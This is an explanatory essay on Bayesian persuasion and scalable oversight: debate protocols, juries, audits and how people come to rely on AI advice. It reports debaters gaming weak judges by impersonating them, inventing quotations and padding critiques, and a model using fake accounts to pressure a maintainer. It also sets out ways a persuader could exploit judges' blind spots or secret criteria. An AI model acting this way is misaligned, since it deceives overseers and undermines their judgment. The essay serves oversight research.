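A persuader can win most of its cases before a perfectly rational judge who knows exactly what it is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. He and the judge both know that 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she would acquit everyone.

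The prosecutor has to report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so a perfect test would get him 30 convictions. He does better with a less accurate test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that a defendant with an incriminating result has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, even though he never lies and she reasons correctly.

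He can't do any better than that. Let p be the probability of guilt before the investigation, t the lowest probability at which the judge convicts, and q the share of cases in which she does. A rational judge's probabilities after seeing the evidence must average out to p, because otherwise she could predict which way the evidence would move her and move there straight away. Her probability is at least t when she convicts and at least zero when she acquits, so

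p ≥ q × t, and therefore q ≤ p / t

When the prior probability of guilt, p, is 0.3 and the judge's threshold for convicting, t, is 0.5, the persuader can secure a conviction at most 60% of the time. If the judge commits in advance to a threshold of 0.9, that limit falls to one third.

| | Convicts at 0.5 | Convicts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions per 100 defendants | 60 | 33.3 |
| Innocent people convicted | 30 | 3.3 |
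| Right verdicts | 70 | 96.7 |

At the lower threshold, the judge is right no more often than if she acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence. The higher threshold helps her because it forces the prosecutor to order a better test.

The judge has to stick to her threshold, though. If the prosecutor brings evidence that makes guilt 60% likely, she would be right more often by convicting, and if he expects her to give in, he will never order the better test. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who could bind herself to acquit unless she was certain of guilt would force him to reveal everything. But a strict threshold does harm if no available evidence can meet it. If the best test can only make her 80% sure of guilt, a judge who insists on 90% acquits everyone and is right in 70% of cases, while one who accepts 80% is right in 92.5%.

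The limit also applies to persuaders who can hide results or lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no way of communicating with a rational judge gains a persuader more than the prosecutor's method. They add that if persuasion systematically harms people, those people are probably not fully rational. Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators accepted more wrong answers after a model was trained for approval. These evaluators fit that description, so the limit of p / t does not apply to judges like them.

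Kamenica and Gentzkow also describe a car salesman who frankly tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which makes the rest more willing to buy. An AI system that sometimes argues against its own side may be doing the same, so a few concessions are not good evidence of honesty.

### Sceptical judges and rival persuaders

The judge can do better in older models. Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast their model with separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which the persuader already knows the facts and must tell the truth, but may leave some facts out. A sceptical judge can then learn everything by assuming the worst about whatever is missing.

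For example, suppose each AI developer knows what percentage of its system's references are invented, and the figure is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Each can publish a verified figure or stay silent. If judges assume that a silent developer is average, at 3%, developers at 1% and 2% will publish. Those still silent then average 4%, so developers at 3% publish too. That raises the average to 4.5%, so developers at 4% also publish, and everyone knows that any developer still silent is at 5%.

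This works only if the judge can verify what she hears, knows which way the persuader wants to push her, and knows that the persuader has the information. If some developers have never measured their error rate, a developer that measured 5% can pretend that it hasn't measured its own. The supersonic panel has the same problem. The system that defends "exploratory research" never mentions an airline timetable, but the judges can count that omission against the system only if they know it looked for one.

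Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between persuaders can make up for a judge's lack of scepticism. When two persuaders want opposite verdicts, each will produce the facts that the other leaves out, so even a rather naive judge ends up well informed. This works only if each persuader knows the facts the other omits, can prove them and really wants the opposite verdict, and if the judge understands the proof.

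AI debate relies on much the same idea, and its theorists have found several ways for it to fail:

- *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debaters whose rewards don't strictly oppose each other may gain by colluding. It also warns that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge.
- A dishonest debater may split an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol to limit this.
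- Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who proposed the method, ask whether any argument will work if the first debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes.

### Persuading a panel of voters

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method extends to a group if the persuader has to show everyone the same evidence. If five judges all convict when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5, they all change their minds together, and the prosecutor still wins a conviction 60% of the time, whatever the voting rule. Judges with different thresholds do better. If their thresholds are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a prosecutor who needs three votes must satisfy the judge at 0.7, which limits his conviction rate to 43%. If he needs all five votes, he must satisfy the judge at 0.9, which limits it to 33%.

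A persuader that can tell each judge something different may do much better. Take five judges who all convict at 0.5, with a simple majority deciding. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor shows all five an incriminating result. If the defendant is innocent, he does one of two things:

- In five-sevenths of cases, he shows an incriminating result to three judges picked at random and a clean result to the other two.
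- In the remaining two-sevenths, he shows all five a clean result.

Each judge then sees an incriminating result for 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, so she votes to convict in those cases. The panel convicts all 30 guilty defendants and 50 of the 70 innocent ones, a conviction rate of 80%. Although each judge has reasoned correctly about what she saw, the panel does worse than any one of them would have done alone.

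The calculation assumes that each judge votes on her own evidence without considering what the others might have seen. If the judges compared their evidence, the trick would fail, because a 3–2 split occurs only when the defendant is innocent. Judges who vote privately to avoid conformity should therefore receive identical material, or show each other what they received before the verdict becomes final. This matters when an AI system talks to each member of a panel separately.

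### How a persuader could use each protocol

Fixed criteria stop a judge from changing her standards, but they also give the persuader a target. In the prosecutor example, the evidence is only just strong enough to convict. If an AI system needs 7 out of 10 to pass, training will tend to produce answers that score 7 by whatever route is easiest. A cluster of scores just above the pass mark would be a reason to look more closely. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar problem in language models trained on judgments made without a reference answer.

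Independent votes fail when all the judges read the same argument, because their shared error doesn't average out. The method of combining the votes can make this worse. Weighting by confidence did best in Carro and colleagues' simulated votes, but a persuader that knew about the weights would try to make a few judges very sure. Two judges with a confidence of 90 outweigh three with a confidence of 55. In a Delphi study that reports the mean, the persuader could focus on one panelist. If five panelists all estimate 40 and one then moves to 90, the mean rises to 50 while the median stays at 40.

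A persuader may also invent supporters. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that, in a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer. An anonymous online panel therefore has to check that its members are real people, which is easy if the organiser knows their names and the other panelists don't.

In the analysis of competing hypotheses, supporting evidence doesn't count in a hypothesis's favor. A persuader that knew this would stop collecting support for its own answer and look for evidence that seemed inconsistent with the rival answer. Against a devil's advocate, it could raise and answer a weak objection first, so that the advocate would seem to be repeating a point already dealt with.

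Facilitators and briefings are attractive targets because a persuader that controls them doesn't have to convince the judges one by one. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an official body that usually reports honestly but sometimes says whatever a political leader wants, and the reader can't tell which. Suppose, as in the prosecutor example, that a claim has a 30% chance of being true and a judge accepts claims she thinks are at least 50% likely. If honest briefings are always right and captured ones always support the claim, she keeps trusting favourable briefings until the persuader has captured more than three-sevenths of them, about 43%. At that limit she accepts 60% of claims, the same share the prosecutor could win. A judge who requires 90% would stop trusting them once the persuader had captured more than one in 21.

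Both judges need a good estimate of how often the persuader captures a briefing. An organiser who has never checked a briefing against its sources doesn't have that estimate.

### Debaters that train against their judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained an AI system against a judge and recorded what it learned. The judge was a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. They used hard mathematics problems so they could check the answers. The system's rewards came from the judge's verdicts, and it never saw the answer key in training.

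In the comparison condition, a model called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its answer was right. Alice's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained comments like these 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

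In the debate condition, a second copy of the model, Bob, wrote a critique of each solution. The judge voted eight times, and Alice and Bob split the reward in proportion to the votes, so if Alice won six, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when she trained on the right answers. The gain over training without a critic is modest, but her accuracy also didn't collapse after the peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

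Debate achieved this only with a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the players. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. At 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, though Alice's accuracy held up.

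A word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. The limit addresses a weakness that the researchers had noticed, but a stronger debater might find another that they missed.

Instructions affected behaviour much less than rewards did. The judge was told to ignore persuasive language. In some runs, Bob was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but he ended up nitpicking exactly as he did when told to attack. When Alice was told to give wrong answers, she soon learned to solve the problems because that won more votes. Just telling a persuader to be fair probably won't keep it fair if training rewards winning.

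The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the stronger judge, although she, like Bob, resorted to capital letters and accusations. Letting her reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

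Some other changes didn't help. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, Alice learned to exploit it even faster. Making her set out her solution in numbered steps lowered her best accuracy. Debating a critic that didn't train alongside her worked no better than having no critic, which suggests that a fixed defence falls behind an opponent that keeps learning.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues was less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues report that its solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should resolve their disagreement together because persuading a judge can conflict with telling the truth. That would remove the incentive to win the argument, but it would also remove the rival that Milgrom and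 Roberts relied on.

All these judges were language models. Human judges are harder to train against directly, because nobody could ask a person the same question eight times for every solution in a long training run. But Alice didn't need to understand the judge to exploit it. A system trained on the approval of millions of people it talks to could learn people's weaknesses in the same way.

### Juries with different blind spots

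Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate is vulnerable to any systematic error in its judge, because debaters can steer the argument towards that error. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) proposes a partial remedy called "debate-by-jury", in which several jurors vote. If one juror is easily impressed by statistics and another by personal stories, an argument that exploits the first juror's weakness may not persuade the second. This depends on the jurors' errors being fairly unrelated, because voting can amplify a bias they share.

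The theory has to deal with a persuader that searches for the jury's weak points. Carro and colleagues discuss a paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that stresses the difference between this worst case and the average case. The difference can be large. In an invented example, each juror falls for one misleading argument in ten, the jurors' blind spots are unrelated, and the persuader can privately test 1,000 arguments and use the best one.

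| Jurors | Chance that a random argument fools the majority | Chance that at least one of 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Practically 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 99.98% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 59% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 3% |

A five-person jury offers almost no protection against this search, though it looks very safe when the arguments are random. Fifteen jurors would do much better, at least until the persuader tried a million arguments. If the jurors all had the same blind spots, every row would look like the first.

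Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, which used assigned statements, tested the average case rather than the worst argument a debater could find.

The judges in AI juries seem to be far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between judges' errors in juries made up of copies of one model. On one benchmark, it was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 juries and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax juries. By the formula for correlated errors, even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.7 would be worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

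*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave a panel of three stronger language models 83 cases in which one automated judge had been confidently wrong. The panel's median verdict was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. A persuader that had found an argument to fool the first judge would have needed to change little, if anything, to fool the panel.

Human jurors may differ more from each other than these models do, but they also share misconceptions, including the one about supersonic aircraft. An organiser would have to choose jurors who make different mistakes, which requires a record of how each has judged questions with known answers. Recruiting people of different ages and professions may or may not produce such a jury.

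Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to strengthen the debate protocol so that it can partly tolerate systematic errors by people. The analysis depends on an assumption about how often people are wrong. Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone would choose that figure, and an organiser deciding the size of a jury would face the same question.

### Secret criteria and random thresholds

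An organiser could also keep the persuader from learning the rules in detail. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model covers a judge whose preferences the persuader doesn't know. To the persuader, the judge's decision is then partly random, so it has to choose evidence that works on average.

The prosecutor example suggests that this can be very effective. Suppose the judge tosses a coin before each case and sets her threshold for conviction at 0.5 on heads and 0.9 on tails. The prosecutor knows about the coin but doesn't see the result. If he orders the crude test, he gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants on heads and none on tails, an average of 30. If he orders a test good enough for the strict threshold, he gets 33 either way. He therefore orders the better test every time, and the judge gets evidence as good as if she were always strict. She needs to be strict in only slightly more than four-ninths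 of cases to get this result.

This method works even though the prosecutor knows the odds. Secret criteria are more fragile, because every verdict reveals something about them. If a panel scores answers on sourcing and clarity with a secret weight for each, a system could submit pairs of answers whose winner would show whether the weight on sourcing is above or below a certain value. Each verdict would halve the range of possible weights, and seven would narrow it to less than one percentage point. Real judges are less consistent, so the system would need more attempts, but it gets a great many during training.

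General records can leak information too. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who is new to a court and doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. It works out what she can infer from that figure and how she should then design her case.

Secrecy also harms honest systems and their developers. A developer that doesn't know the standards can't try to meet them for good reasons or complain that the judges misapplied them. The judges could also change secret criteria halfway through without anyone noticing, which precommitment was supposed to prevent. An organiser can avoid most of these problems by publishing the kinds of criteria, lodging the exact weights with a third party, releasing them after the verdict, and setting new weights for the next round.

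### Choosing the judges by lot

Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges may be better than one judge's verdict. If the organiser draws the judges after the persuader has finished its argument, the persuader can't study them or tailor its argument to them.

Even when judges are drawn at random, the persuader can tailor its arguments to the population they come from. If most people in a large pool would believe the invented budget figure, a random panel of five is even more likely to accept it than a single random judge. The persuader can also send different messages to different judges once the discussion has started. And if the same pool serves for thousands of verdicts, training on those verdicts will gradually fit the persuader's arguments to that pool, so the organiser has to keep bringing in new people.

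### Audits against known answers

An overseer can check whether a persuader is misleading its judges by adding hidden questions whose answers she already knows. If the persuader misleads them on 5% of questions, a set of 20 hidden questions has a 64% chance of including at least one such case, and a set of 60 has a 95% chance. Based on Kenton and colleagues' results, she can also watch for approval rising over time while the judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which means the persuader has started to exploit the judge.

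Audits can also deter deception. Suppose a system gains one point each time it misleads a judge without being caught, and one question in ten is audited. Misleading the judge then lowers its expected score only if the penalty for getting caught is more than nine points. This assumes that audits always detect the deception and that training responds to rare, large penalties according to their expected value.

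Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, propose auditing a debate system before it is used. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model of each pair debating and the weaker one judging. Debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on their accuracy measure in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken and treated the critic's opinion as testimony.

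An organiser could measure both in advance on problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairs were also the most capable. None of the debaters had trained against the judge, so a pair that passed the audit could still fail later.

Any audit of this kind has two main difficulties. The system may recognise the test questions and behave well only on those. And the questions people can already answer are mostly easy, whereas they need AI systems for hard ones. An overseer can partly address the second problem by planting errors. She takes an answer that experts have checked, inserts a false budget figure and sees whether the panel notices. But the panel's score measures only how well it catches the kind of error she thought of planting, and a trained persuader would look for other kinds.

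## How can judges resist manipulation and stay open to good arguments?

A panel could catch every planted error by rejecting every answer an AI system gives, but it would also reject the correct answers. Similarly, a judge who never changes her mind is safe from manipulation, but nobody can correct her mistakes. If she believes that supersonic aircraft never carried passengers, a real airline timetable listing supersonic flights won't change her mind. Researchers testing any protocol therefore need to count the good arguments that judges reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

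### Counting right and wrong changes of mind

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) describe two ratios for this. People answer a question alone, see an AI's advice and answer again. The ratios cover only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right.
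- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong.

If a judge's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to about 1, she isn't telling good advice from bad, however often she changes her mind. Always following the AI gives scores of 1 and 0, never following it gives 0 and 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 on both, on average. In Chen, Luo and Sra's experiment on planning meals for someone with diabetes, the scores were 0.42 and 0.54, so people followed the AI about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

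Carro and colleagues' experiment allows a similar comparison between debate and consultancy:

| | Wrong at first, switched to right | Right at first, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Judges who questioned a single advocate corrected at least as large a share of their mistakes as judges who read a debate, but they gave up right answers just as readily. Debate seems to have made judges more selective, mostly by helping them keep right answers. (Some consultants defended the answer the judge had already chosen, so the consultancy figures probably understate how often a consultant who disagreed changed a judge's mind.)

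Someone who copies an adviser that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will believe every false thing it says. Accuracy alone can hide this problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI. Sixteen reported accuracy, but only ten measured relative AI reliance (how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice), and nine measured relative self-reliance (how often people who start out right reject wrong advice). Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, so they provide little evidence about trained overseers.

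Research on explanations shows why both ratios matter. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the AI's prediction. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, so according to the study, these gains should not be taken as evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

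The ratios also leave out cases where the person and the AI agree at first, as Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) point out in *Does More Advice Help?*. A very suspicious judge might abandon a right answer because a system she distrusts gave the same one, and neither ratio would count her mistake.

### How common does manipulation have to be?

The warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested cut the success of manipulative assistants by 35.0 percentage points and that of honest ones by 8.6. Let m be the share of assistants that are manipulative, and c the cost of a successful manipulation divided by the cost of losing a good decision. The warden is worth having if

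m × 35.0 × c > (1 − m) × 8.6

which is the same as

m > 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0c)

In simulated conversations, where language models played the users, the reductions were 22.3 and 14.8 points. The table shows how common manipulation has to be in each case for the warden to be worth using.

| Cost of a successful manipulation | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a lost good decision | 20% | 40% |
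| Ten times as much | 2.4% | 6.2% |

If 5 in 100 assistants are manipulative, a warden for real users does more harm than good when both errors are equally serious, but it is clearly worth having when a manipulation is ten times as serious. An organiser could therefore switch the warden on when a coding assistant asks for access to a user's files and leave it off when the user is choosing a restaurant.

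These thresholds are rough, since the experiment had only 120 participants and an overseer rarely knows how many systems are manipulative. A warden's effect on honest advice also varies. In the business-pitch scenario, users with an honest assistant chose the better plan more often when they had a warden. The simulated wardens differed in how much good advice they undermined, and two small models struck the best balance. Making a warden more accurate would help more than making it more suspicious.

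### Questions with no answer key

These calculations depend on knowing which verdicts were right. Suppose the supersonic panel has to decide whether to allow flights that save passengers three hours but wake people under the flight path. The judges can check the noise measurements, but they have no established correct answer for how much lost sleep an hour saved is worth.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that overreliance on AI is harder to detect in ethical judgments and life choices, where it may also matter more. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that even inconsistent AI advice can influence people's moral judgments, and that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A panel that already favours the flights might accept a poor argument for them.

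Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, thinks the danger could be much greater. Machine-learning systems can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data, and an attacker can search for inputs that make them fail. Dai suspects that human values similarly lead to sensible judgments in familiar situations and almost random ones elsewhere. An AI system could exploit this unintentionally. If someone asked it for the best moral argument on a question, it might produce one that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

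Dai also thinks that attackers have an advantage. A manipulator can easily check whether the target accepted a conclusion, so an AI system can learn to manipulate by trial and error. Training a system to defend people is harder, because somebody first has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. People who refused to listen to anyone would protect themselves from manipulation but stop developing morally. Dai still includes these risks, as "human-AI safety", in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*.

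Dai accepts that it helps for people to reason slowly and notice when an argument conflicts with their intuitions, but notes that reasoning and intuition can fail together, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true and easily finds reasons for it. The concern that AI would mislead people still rests mainly on an analogy with machine learning. The analogy is a reason to study how people judge moral arguments, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI would mislead them.

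Irving and Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) for studying this question by experiment. They suspect that debate amplifies whatever ability its judges have. Good judges would follow arguments they couldn't have thought of themselves, while biased judges would reward debaters for exploiting their biases. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knows whether most people are above it.

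Irving and Askell proposed starting debate experiments with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't, then moving towards questions of value. Because AI systems couldn't debate well in 2019, Irving and Askell suggested having people play the debaters. Today's systems can debate, but it is still uncertain whether someone who judges factual debates well will also judge moral ones well.

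Some answers to questions of value can be partly checked. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning names that sounded either white or African American. The names changed the chance of a reply. Most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so we can tell that something was wrong without knowing which applicants deserved a reply.

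An experimenter could test the supersonic panel in the same way, by changing the order of the arguments or the name of the AI system that wrote them. If the verdicts change, something other than the reasons has influenced the judges. A judge who never changes her mind would pass this test, so the experimenter should also change a relevant detail, such as whether the flights wake a thousand people or a million, and check whether the judges respond. People would still have to agree on which details are relevant, which is itself partly a question of value.

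Judges can also reject a good argument because they have misunderstood the question. This happened in an informal debate that Irving and Askell held about theoretical computer science. The judge believed the dishonest debater, and the honest one never realised that the judge had misunderstood. In their next debate, they let judges ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but they complicate the advice to keep a judge's first answer from a persuader. A judge who reveals her doubts helps an honest debater see what to explain, even though a dishonest one can exploit them. It may be safest for her to reveal them only when both sides can respond.

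### Is a fair procedure enough?

If nobody can check whether a moral verdict is right, perhaps people can only check how the judges reached it. On this view, a verdict is acceptable if the judges heard every side, had time to think, and were not deceived or bullied. One reason for this view, given in a comment on *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, is that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. If conversations with an AI turned a whole town vegetarian, an animal rights campaigner and a cattle farmer would probably disagree about whether the AI had corrupted anyone.

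Irving and Askell ideally want to know what people would say with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and help noticing their biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it, so a procedure such as debate has to approximate it. They note that, in practice, any scheme for training AI on human judgments is also a proposed definition of what it means for AI to share human values.

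A fair procedure can still give a wrong answer if some moral answers are right. In a society where everyone shared a prejudice, a fair panel might endorse it. But even people who believe in right answers need some way to look for them, so they also have a reason to care about the procedure.

But the values of whoever writes the rules will affect them. A panel of frequent flyers will probably reach a different verdict from a panel of people who live under the flight path. A rule that favours calm, factual statements helps whoever has the noise measurements, and may disadvantage a mother describing what broken sleep has done to her child. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden could be similarly biased and treat some value systems with more suspicion than others.

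Defenders of protocols can reply that a discussion without rules is biased too, since it tends to favour whoever talks most. If the rules are public, people living under the flight path can see that they have no seat on the panel and demand one, and they might get it if the rules can also be revised.

But a persuader could also argue for revising the rules. As with criteria that drift, an observer may struggle to tell a real improvement from a successful manipulation. An organiser could apply each change only to later questions and require approval from people who haven't heard the current arguments. These safeguards would make it harder to rewrite the rules to win one case, though they wouldn't make the rules neutral.

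### Taking longer to decide

Judges who can't tell whether an argument is good can postpone the decision. Irving and Askell hope that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. A developer can often wait and gather more information, though a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve. Waiting can do harm, however, for instance by delaying a system that would have diagnosed patients correctly. It also favors persuaders who want nothing to change, since they only have to keep raising doubts.

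There is some indirect evidence on delay. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, making people wait 30 seconds for an AI's suggestion worked about as well as making them answer first. Most of the shift in views on immigration at the Dallas deliberative poll later faded. A second vote some months after the first would therefore show which changes of mind last, though not why the others didn't. Waiting also won't expose an invented budget figure unless somebody uses the time to check it.

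Second opinions have the same trade-off as other defences. In two experiments, Lu and colleagues asked 944 people whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. People who always saw a second opinion followed the AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected its right advice more often. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. Telling people that the second opinion came from a person rather than another AI made no difference.

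In a third experiment with 336 people, some could request a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often than similar people who never saw a second opinion, and they didn't reject correct advice more often. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because people chose whether to ask, those who did may have differed from the comparison group in other ways.

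An organiser can make a second panel more than a second opinion by requiring both panels to agree before acting on an argument. Suppose a misleading argument convinces 40% of panels and a good one convinces 80%. If two panels judge independently, both accept the misleading argument 16% of the time and the good one 64% of the time. Requiring agreement therefore lowers the acceptance rate by 24 percentage points for misleading arguments and 16 for good ones. By the same reasoning as for the warden, if accepting a misleading argument is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the rule does more good than harm when more than 40% of arguments are misleading. If accepting a misleading argument is ten times as harmful, that threshold falls to about 6%. The second panel will block fewer misleading arguments if it has the same weaknesses as the first.

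Making decisions reversible limits the damage from a successful manipulation, so judges can be more open to new arguments. For example, a city could allow supersonic flights for six months and then vote again. This works less well when the manipulation has changed people's values, because the people who could reverse the decision may no longer want to.

A Forethought podcast episode with the blogger Matthew Adelstein discusses a much larger version of this problem: whether people who hand major decisions to AI should be able to take back control. Keeping that option would let them correct a mistake, but it would also let a later persuader talk them out of a good arrangement. Another question in the episode is whether people could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than they are. If they couldn't, they might mistake its best arguments for manipulation and reverse a decision that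 was right.

None of the experiments on persuasive AI described here tested reversible decisions. An organiser who relies on being able to reverse a decision could at least record the original reasons for it and include in the later vote people who never heard the persuader's argument.
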